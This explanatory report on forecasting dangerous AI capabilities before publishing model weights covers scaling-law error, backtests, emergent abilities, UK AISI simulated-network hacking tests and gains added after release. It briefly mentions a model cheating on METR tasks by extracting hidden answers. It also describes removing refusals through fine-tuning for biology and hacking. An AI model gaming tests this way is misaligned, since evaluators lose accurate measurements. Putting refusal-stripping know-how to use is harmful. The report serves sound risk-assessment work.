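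The usual simple curve does not fit many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose results had looked predictable on average. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

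The pattern for a single task could change with how the experiment was set up. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, one research group's models improved steadily with scale, while another group's scores went up and down. One difference was that the second group gave fewer answer choices per question. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, one group's data seemed to show no trend because that group's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues conclude that each investigator has to check that a scaling law holds in their own setting, but they say better methods may make task scores more predictable.

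### How far forecasts have held up

The most encouraging results come from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025). For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a simple curve relating accuracy directly to compute, using runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations. It predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of 2.0 points. Predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, was less accurate because the errors of the two stages compounded.

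The error varied a good deal between benchmarks. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. When Krajewski and colleagues tried a more flexible curve, which can change slope once, the average error rose to 2.5 points and the error on GSM8K to 8.1. Each curve did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so a developer could not have known from the overall result which to trust on a thirteenth.

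The experiment's conditions were also close to ideal for forecasting. The fitted runs spanned a 2,000-fold range of compute, and the prediction extended less than tenfold beyond that range. All the models had the same architecture, data and ratio of data to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit any run that scored within 5 points of random guessing, because such results were too noisy, but a developer testing for a dangerous ability may have only results like these.

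In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly forecasts get worse with distance. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and had each model write out solutions to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They then held out the largest fully trained model and repeatedly tried to predict its success rate from models trained with less compute, changing the compute limit each time.

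On GSM8K, the predictions were useful as long as the best model in the fit had at least a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted curve kept changing as more models were added. Within the useful range, the error levelled off at about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, so a model that solves 10% of problems would be forecast to solve between 8% and 13%.

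That limit of two orders of magnitude applied when the model had one attempt or 100 attempts at each problem. With 10,000 attempts, the limit shrank to about one and a half orders, or 30x. The shorter limit matters for some kinds of misuse, because someone who has downloaded the weights and can check answers automatically, for example by running attack code to see if it works, can let the model fail thousands of times.

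Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated the same scaling law several times, each time from a fresh sample of 128 training runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor, the loss that remains however large the model gets. Small models' losses are so far above the floor that it is hard to estimate from them.

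Error in the slope adds to this. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the loss above the floor as compute raised to a negative power, which sets the slope. The effect of an error in that power therefore grows with the logarithm of how far the developer extrapolates. If the developer's estimate of the power is wrong by 0.02, the forecast of the loss above the floor is off by about 5% at 10 times the compute and 15% at 1,000 times. Zhao and Ren add that a power law holds only between two plateaus, and the developer cannot predict from results inside that range where the far one begins.

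In the 2026 experiments, a curve fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters still predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well. The larger model is eight times the size and, if data grows in proportion, uses around 60 times the compute. This fit required trying 256 training settings at each size. With only 4 or 16 settings, the small models were so unevenly tuned that no scaling law was visible. A developer's past releases were built by different teams at different times, so their results are likely to scatter for the same reason.

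Krajewski and colleagues describe a longer-range forecast, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute. This shows that a long-range forecast can succeed, but the success rate was an average, and OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

All these forecasts stay within one family of models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts across families in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They ordered 38 models from different developers by release date, split them into four groups, and predicted each later group's scores from the groups before it. They measured error only on the best models of their time. Of the six methods, the best had a typical error of 8 points and the worst had 20. The best method used the release date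 to forecast a general ability score, then converted that into a benchmark score. Predicting directly from compute gave a typical error of 12 points.

If the errors are roughly normal, a typical error of 12 points requires a margin of about 20 points to be 95% safe. The worked example needs that much only for a 100x step. The results are noisy because few models were at the frontier in any period, but the gap between 2 points in Apple's controlled runs and 8 to 20 here is too wide to be explained by noise. It reflects factors that compute doesn't measure, such as better data and training methods. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that their forecasts may be too low because they did not account for models that use more compute on each answer.

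### Estimating the upper edge

A trend line fitted to past results estimates how a typical model with a given amount of compute will score, but the danger from publishing weights depends on the best version anyone makes from them. Two models built with equal compute can score very differently depending on what their developers did after pretraining, and a typical score averages skilful work at that stage with poor work.

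Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the edge directly, as the score that only 2% of models with a given pretraining compute exceed. They used results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted the curve by quantile regression, which here penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Ordinary curve-fitting penalises both equally. The heavier penalty pushes the curve up until about 98% of the models lie under it. They did not use the single highest score because freak results are common.

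At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, the upper edge of model scores was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. Models straight out of pretraining were already close to the edge on knowledge tests, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. So a developer that fits its curve to models before their later training will predict scores about right for knowledge tests, but much too low for reasoning tests.

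To test whether the edge lasts, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the edge stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result for planning, but for safety it means that as many as 4% of new models may exceed the edge, twice the intended share. In mathematics, the edge kept rising because developers had found better ways to teach models the subject, so more of the newer models exceeded the old edge than the fit allowed.

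These checks covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they are evidence that an edge lasts for some months at the same compute, but they don't test whether it extends to larger models. A developer therefore has to combine the two methods. It can take the best score anyone has obtained from each of its earlier models, including versions that outsiders fine-tuned, fit the curve to those scores, and add the margin for distance.

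Even the 98% edge may be too low for open weights. If people make 5,000 modified versions of a published model, about 100 of them will exceed the edge even if it is exactly right. How far they exceed it depends on gains made after release, which need a separate allowance.

### Backtesting a step size

A developer can't check the assumptions behind the formula's margin in advance, but it can check how well the same procedure would have worked in the past. In a backtest, the developer sets aside its newest models, fits the curve to the older ones, computes the upper bound for each model it set aside, and compares that bound with the model's real score. It repeats this with different cut-off points to get results at several distances. The step size to use is the largest distance at which the upper bound held, provided it also held at every shorter distance.

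In an example with invented scores, eight models, each with 3.2 times the compute of the one before, score 12, 17, 19, 27, 29, 38, 46 and 54 points. The developer fits a straight line to the scores and uses the formula to calculate 95% upper bounds.

| Models in the fit | Distance to hidden model | Upper bound | Actual score | Did the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 3.2x | 39.3 | 38 | Yes |
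| First six | 3.2x | 46.7 | 46 | Yes |
| First seven | 3.2x | 55.1 | 54 | Yes |
| First five | 10x | 44.5 | 46 | No |
| First six | 10x | 52.3 | 54 | No |
| First five | 32x | 49.8 | 54 | No |

The bound held at 3.2x and failed at 10x, so the developer has support for a 3.2x step and none for a larger one. However, the central estimates at 3.2x were 34, 41 and 49 points, and the real scores were 4 to 5 points higher all three times. If the line were right, the misses should fall on both sides of it. Misses all in one direction mean that the true curve bends upwards, and the developer should try another form of curve before relying on a bound that held by about a point.

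Three successes are also weak evidence. A bound that holds only 37% of the time would still pass all three tests about one time in twenty. To rule out a true rate below 95% with the same confidence, a developer would need 59 independent tests without a failure, and no developer has that many generations of models. Running the backtest on many tests and many small models helps, but the results are not independent, since a single change in training methods can raise all the scores together.

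Some work on scaling laws already follows this practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a law to models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, leaving out one size at a time and predicting it from the others. It takes the error on the largest size as the best estimate of extrapolation error, and treats forecasts for models of 1 and 2 billion parameters as uncertain by at least that much. The error could be larger because a backtest only covers increases in size that the developer has already made.

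Predicting the results of a hidden mid-sized model is easy because the data include both larger and smaller ones, so it doesn't test a forecast beyond the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this point about conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the errors made on hidden cases and so doesn't need those errors to follow a normal distribution. The hidden cases have to lie in the direction of the forecast, so a developer planning a larger model should hide its largest models, and one planning to train for longer should hide its longest runs.

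*Practical Scaling Laws* also warns against the common shortcut of refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data and reporting how much the forecasts vary. This bootstrap method measures uncertainty about the curve but leaves out the scatter of a new model around it. That amounts to dropping the 1 under the root in the formula above, which would cut the margin for a 4x step in the five-model example from 14 points to about 10.

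Conformal prediction needs at least 19 held-out errors to give a finite 95% upper bound. It also assumes that the new case resembles the held-out ones. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that conformal intervals do not "control extrapolation behaviour outside the support of the calibration data". If a developer has only tested forecasts at 3x, its record gives no guarantee at 10x.

For the backtest to be fair, the developer has to make every choice using only what it would have known at the time. If it chooses the form of the curve after seeing all eight scores, the hidden models' scores have already influenced the predictions of those scores. It should also use today's tools to run the same version of the test on every model. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain from one model to the next comes from testers getting better at their work.

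### Dangerous tasks and new training methods

The two orders of magnitude that Schaeffer and colleagues found are not enough to justify 100x steps, because they were predicting school mathematics for a family of models that shared data and a training method. The largest of those models used 2 × 10²² operations, about a fiftieth of the compute at which Zhang and colleagues drew their edge. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured distance in raw compute. This is the same as effective compute when the training recipe stays constant, but the recipe usually changes between real releases.

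Changing the training recipe adds error beyond what comes from extrapolating further. When Hu and colleagues applied the standard curves to model families left out of the fit, which used different data and in one case a different architecture, the errors were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. The 2026 work by Lourie and colleagues explains part of this. Models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they learned from the same data, but this no longer holds when the data changes. If a developer adds a large body of biology papers to its next model's training data, its earlier models' results lose most of their value for predicting the new model's abilities in biology.

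There is much less evidence on dangerous tasks themselves. The best measure of whether a model helps people do harm is an experiment in which some participants have the model and others don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such studies can take months, while new models appear every week. It proposes training a statistical model on past experiments to estimate the harm a new model enables from its benchmark scores alone. This tool does not yet exist. Human trials would still be used for spot checks and when the estimate crosses a set threshold. The paper also says that the benchmarks that give warning will probably differ between biology and cyberattacks, so a developer would have to work out separately for each domain how far results from smaller models extend.

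Even when a forecast on a general capability scale is good, a small error on that scale can be a large one in practical terms. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their combined capability scale three years ahead and converted the result into task length, which gave 17 weeks with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval includes two months, so a reviewer couldn't use the forecast to settle whether a model could carry out a two-month attack on its own.

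A developer should expect larger errors on dangerous tasks than these studies found on ordinary ones. If its own backtest in the relevant domain supports a different extrapolation distance than the literature does, it should use the distance from the backtest. But if all its models score near zero in that domain, the backtest will pass at every distance, because a forecast of near-zero scores will always be right. The backtest therefore has to include some tests that the older models sometimes pass.

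## Checking whether a dangerous capability could appear within one step

A model may always fail at a dangerous task, and the next release may usually succeed. If every score so far is near zero, the developer's fitted curve and backtest give no warning. This can happen without any abrupt change in training. When a task has many parts that must all go right, steady improvement at the parts produces a sudden improvement at the whole task.

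### How steady gains produce a jump

A model that succeeds at each action with probability *p* completes a 20-action task with probability *p*²⁰, if every action must succeed and failures are independent.

| Success rate per action | Whole task completed | Average actions completed | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 1.5 | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 2.3 | 99% |
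| 80% | 1% | 4.0 | 89% |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 | 27% |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 | 1% |
| 99% | 82% | 18.0 | under 0.1% |

A developer that gives each model ten attempts and counts only completed tasks will probably record zero when the success rate per action is 60%, 70% and 80%, and could easily mistake those zeros for a flat trend. Suppose success per action follows the S-curve from the earlier forecasting example, on which the odds multiply by 7.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. The 4x capability step that brings the model up to 80% per action then raises its task completion rate from almost nothing to only 1%. The next 4x step raises success per action to 93% and task completion to 24%, and another raises task completion to 64%.

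In real tasks, unlike in this calculation, models can often notice a failed action and try again. With one retry per action, an action that works 80% of the time works 96% of the time, and the completion rate goes from 1% to 44%. A model can therefore make the whole jump by learning to recover from its mistakes, without getting better at any single action.

Actions also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 19 actions and 1% of the time at the remaining one, it completes the task less than 1% of the time. A successor that manages the hard action half the time completes the task in 41% of attempts. The average success rate across the 20 actions would hardly show this danger, because it would rise only from 94% to 97%.

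### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It concludes that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³, so a developer could not have used one family's threshold to predict the other's.

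Another of their examples is the Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. A plausible explanation for the current model's failure is therefore poor evidence that the next one will fail too.

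Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. A long answer marked for an exact match is right only if every word or number is right, so the 20-step calculation applies here too. When the same answers are scored by a measure that changes smoothly, the improvement looks gradual.

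Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with apparent jumps, the models' loss on the correct answers improved while the headline scores stayed flat. But they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit for long answers can't explain them.

Later work has supported both sides on different tasks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two standard tests when they scored models by the probability assigned to the right answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In some experiments,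 training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it, but the average over many runs can still rise gradually. A developer usually trains only one model at its largest size, so a forecast of the average would not show whether that model will have the ability.

A developer can choose a step size without settling the dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right that a finer score often reveals progress that a pass-or-fail score hides, which makes it a better basis for a forecast. But harm may depend on whether the whole task succeeds. A criminal who completes only 19 of the 20 actions needed to steal a company's data has not stolen it. Snell and colleagues similarly note that the measure people care about in policy may be inherently discontinuous. The developer should therefore define the danger level as completing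 the whole task, and use the finer score to estimate how far the model is from that level.

### Partial credit

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

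Opus 4.6 completed no full attacks, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and the first failure ended an attempt, that average would imply about 95% success per step and a completion rate of 22%. The same calculation gives a completion rate of 46% for Mythos Preview. Both figures are higher than the models achieved, probably because a few of the steps are much harder than the rest. Even so, a reviewer who had done this calculation for Opus 4.6 would not have expected the completion rate to stay at zero.

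A partial score can also understate a model's ability when one early step blocks everything after it. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers can check whether a model can do the later steps by starting some attempts with the blocking step already done.

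Partial scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the cap, and the institute expected it to get further with more computing. Someone with a copy of the weights could set a higher cap.

### Success over many attempts

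Repeating a test can reveal successes too rare to appear in ten attempts, but it can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. At an 80% success rate per action, a model completes about 1% of tasks, as the table shows, and a developer needs about 260 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. At 70% per action, the developer needs about 3,750. This is impractical for long tasks, but giving partial credit produces a usable estimate from far fewer attempts.

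The number of attempts also affects how dangerous the current model already is. With 100 independent attempts, the model that completes 1% of tasks has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once, so an attacker who can easily retry may not need a stronger model. In an attack on a live network, though, failed attempts can alert its defenders. The institute's simulated networks impose no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there over many attempts is better evidence about offline work, such as searching for flaws in a copy of a program, than about repeated break-ins.

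The developer should therefore decide how many tries an attacker would realistically get and compare the danger level with the model's success rate over that many tries. The model may be closer to the danger level than a one-attempt test suggests. Forecasts of success over thousands of attempts also hold over a shorter range, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for school mathematics.

### Fine-tuning the smaller model on the task

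Partial credit doesn't help if the current model can't do any part of the task. For this case, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on a task to see how close those models already were to doing it without special training.

Snell and colleagues used copies of the OpenLLaMA models, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at intervals during training. They tested the copies on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; GSM8K; CommonsenseQA; and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. Given only a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter copies performed at or near chance on all four tests. The two larger models rose above chance before their training ended. Snell and colleagues made their forecasts from the smallest model alone and used the other two to check those forecasts.

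When they fine-tuned the small copies on a test, accuracy began to rise at an earlier point in training, and more fine-tuning examples moved that point earlier still. They described the rise with a simple bent line:

*accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)*

*L* is the model's loss from pretraining and *E* is the loss at which accuracy starts to improve. *B* is accuracy before the rise, and *A* is how steeply it rises. They then fitted a curve for how *E* moves with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

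*E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C*

Here *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted parameters. Extrapolating this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gave an estimate of when a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. On all four tests, the estimate was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point.

They next removed the most trained copies from the fit, a few at a time, to see how early the method would have worked.

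| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3x |
| GSM8K | 3.9x |
| CoLA | 2.3x |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9x |

According to the paper's summary, predictions worked "up to 4x" ahead. That is accurate for two of the tests but about double the range that worked on the other two. Even the GSM8K figure is slightly overstated, because a forecast made between two successful ones narrowly failed. Nobody could have known in advance which tests could be predicted further ahead.

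Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test, APPS. Meta's three LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. Fine-tuning again made the improvement begin in smaller models. Using the fitted curve, Snell and colleagues forecast that without fine-tuning it would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't test the forecast because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model.

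The method often requires at least a few hundred training examples, which the developer may not have or want to create for some kinds of misuse. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may work less well when an AI agent has to combine many skills, as it does in a long cyberattack. They also don't know whether the method works across models trained in different ways, for example by distillation. The method forecasts when accuracy will start to rise but doesn't forecast how high it will go.

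Still, if fine-tuning on a few hundred examples takes the current model from failure to frequent success, the ability is close. Outsiders can do the same fine-tuning once they have the weights, which is a reason to treat the ability as a risk of the current model as well as the next one.

### One step on a hard simulated network

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported a jump in capability that a pass-or-fail test can't predict. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the institute's hardest test network, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Zero Energy imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts had reviewed its security, and it had no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones, another test network.

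| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An equipment fault at the institute cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The model succeeded in all 11 other runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence.

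In the test described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. That is the right condition for deciding whether to publish weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details, so in effect they started as attackers with a foothold inside the company. The institute plans to test entry from outside and movement from an existing foothold separately.

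These conditions make the absolute result less alarming, but they do not explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. The institute said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so some of the jump may come from the limits of the test rather than from the models. A string of failures is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since a true success rate of 22% remains plausible even after 12 failures in a row.

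Other tests had already suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far behind. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the company's 226 challenges based on real systems and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, a rise from 15% to 38%, or about 3.5 times the odds. The same step that took the models from never succeeding on Zero Energy to always succeeding therefore produced a large but unsurprising gain on a test whose problems range in difficulty. The gain also matches the 3.5x in the FrontierMath example for two models 4 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the distance between these two.

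Broader measures were too imprecise for a reviewer to rule out much. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose above 270 hours if METR counted runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers, as successes.

The earlier results would have justified a warning that the next model might break into a hardened network, but not a forecast that it would do so every time. The institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. It also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not observed in its simulated networks before. A score based on steps along a known route gives little information about a model's ability to find an unknown one.

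### When the tests cannot exclude a crossing

If the next model exists, the developer can run the full task on it, with the same partial scoring and fine-tuning. If it doesn't, the developer has to judge whether measurements of the current model rule out the next model reaching the danger level after the planned step.

Suppose the developer sets the danger level at completing the 20-step task in 10% of attempts, which requires an 89% success rate per action. The current model failed all ten attempts but completed an average of four actions before each failure, so its success rate per action is about 80%. On the S-curve used earlier, a 2.3x step would bring the next model to the danger level, and a 4x step would go well past it.

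However, ten attempts contain only about 50 actions, so the 95% upper bound on the current model's rate is also 89%, and the developer can't rule out that the current model has already reached the danger level. If the developer runs 40 attempts and gets the same average, the bound falls to 85%, which allows a step of about 1.6x. At the illustrative growth rate of 9x per year in Anthropic's policy, that is two and a half months of progress. Uncertainty about the slope of the curve would reduce the step further.

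If measurements cannot rule out that the next model will reach the danger level, the developer should shrink the step until the measurements can rule this out. If the step would then be too small to justify a release, the developer should treat the next model as if it were at the danger level. That means planning to keep the weights private, promising nobody a download, and changing the plan only if thorough tests of the finished model show it is clearly below that level.

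The same applies if partial scores are also zero, because the developer then has no success rate to project forward. Fine-tuning may still support a short step. If the fitted forecast puts the first successes well beyond the next model, the developer has some evidence that the step is safe. But until it has checked the method on tasks like the dangerous one, it should rely on the forecast only to about 2x. That range held on all but one of Snell and colleagues' tests and nearly held on the other.

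## Allowing for improvements made after the weights are public

A developer tests a model for some weeks before release, but other people keep improving it as long as they have copies. They train it on new data, connect it to better tools, run it with more computing power and pair it with other models. The developer should therefore start from the pre-release test score, estimate the highest capability that anyone will reach with the model while it remains in use, and compare that estimate with the danger level.

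People can keep improving a model indefinitely after its release, because nobody can withdraw the weights. Most people with a serious purpose will switch once they can download a stronger model, so the allowance for improvements has to cover at least the time until then. It has to cover a longer period if someone has already built a working system around the older model.

### Ability the tests missed and ability others add

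OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, asks testers to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, including by fine-tuning it if OpenAI will publish the weights. OpenAI still regards any one-time effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and watches for better methods so that it can reassess its tests. If a new test of a hosted model gives a worrying result, the company can tighten its safeguards. It is too late for that once the weights are public, so a developer has to allow for later improvements before releasing them.

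A test score can be too low for two reasons. The testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had (incomplete elicitation), or other people may add capability after release (post-release gain).

Testers can miss an ability by stopping a run too early. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, with a budget under 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that when scores stop rising with more computing, the cause may be a time limit or a cap on the number of turns rather than the model. But no test on release day could measure the effect of a better training method invented a year later.

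A developer can reduce the first error by testing more thoroughly, but can only leave a safety margin for the second. The two errors look alike to outsiders because in both cases a published model turns out to do more than its developer reported.

### Where the gain comes from

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which adds no ability but makes the existing ability available to anyone, or it can teach the model more about a subject. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes under 0.01%. For a model that cost $50 million to train, that is typically less than $500,000 and sometimes less than $5,000.

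Tools and surrounding software let a model look things up, run code, keep notes or divide a job among copies of itself. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 29.7% without tools and 46.0% with them on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More computing at run time also helps, by letting a model work longer or try again.

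Developers can also improve a published model by training it on other models' output. Axios reported that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a 13-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's explanations improved it about as much as 10 times the training compute would have. This method can't improve the strongest model available, because it requires a stronger one to learn from. But a published model can become more capable when another company releases a better one, and the published model's developer can't control that or forecast it from its own tests.

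### How large the gains have been

Davidson and colleagues expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, a factor calculated in the same way as effective compute. A developer can therefore compare it directly with a step or a buffer.

Most of the techniques reviewed were worth more than 5x on at least one benchmark, and many were worth more than 20x. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine was worth over 20x on some tests of facts and arithmetic. Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth over 9x on many benchmarks.

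If a developer keeps its models a factor of 4 in effective compute below the danger level, a single 5x gain takes a model at the edge of that buffer to 1.25 times the danger level. With a 6x buffer, the same gain would leave a factor of only 1.2, which is a month of progress at the illustrative rate of 9x per year. On the logarithmic scale used for compute, the gain would use up 90% of the 6x buffer, before any allowance for extrapolation error.

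However, 5x is not a reliable figure for a model released today. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and warned that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which a technique looks best. The gains were also narrow. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text produced a gain of more than 67x on hard mathematics problems but only about 5x on easier ones. The comparison was also usually with a fairly bare model. Developers now build in step-by-step reasoning and tool use before release, so outsiders can't add those gains a second time. The 2023 figures show how much a model can improve without retraining from scratch, but not how much of that improvement remains to be made after release.

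A more recent case shows that a new method can still bring a large improvement. OpenAI's o1, the first model trained specifically to reason at length before answering, came out in the same year as GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that this training and the longer thinking together improved results on mathematics and science tests as much as about 10x more training compute would have, with a plausible range from 1x to 100x. The extra training probably took less than 20% more compute. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights with a 6x buffer, a company able to repeat that training could have used up the buffer within months. A lone attacker probably could not have, since even a small fraction of a frontier training run is expensive.

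AISI tested the effect of run-time computing by measuring the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. AISI had earlier estimated that the length doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the sevenfold increase is equivalent to about 13 months of progress from newer models. In a separate test on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the user needed no technical skill to get them.

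Whether any of this improvement counts as post-release gain depends on how many tokens the developer allowed in testing. A score measured at 50 million tokens already includes the improvement, while one measured at 2.5 million misses a year's worth of capability that anyone can buy. Even a generous token budget soon becomes outdated, because the price of a token keeps falling.

AISI found that extra run-time computing helps most in subjects where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. A developer may therefore need a much larger allowance for run-time computing in cybersecurity than in biology.

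### Estimating the worst case before release

OpenAI tried to measure what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss before it published the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of the 120-billion-parameter model that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

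They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and made better use of a web browser. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

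The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either domain.

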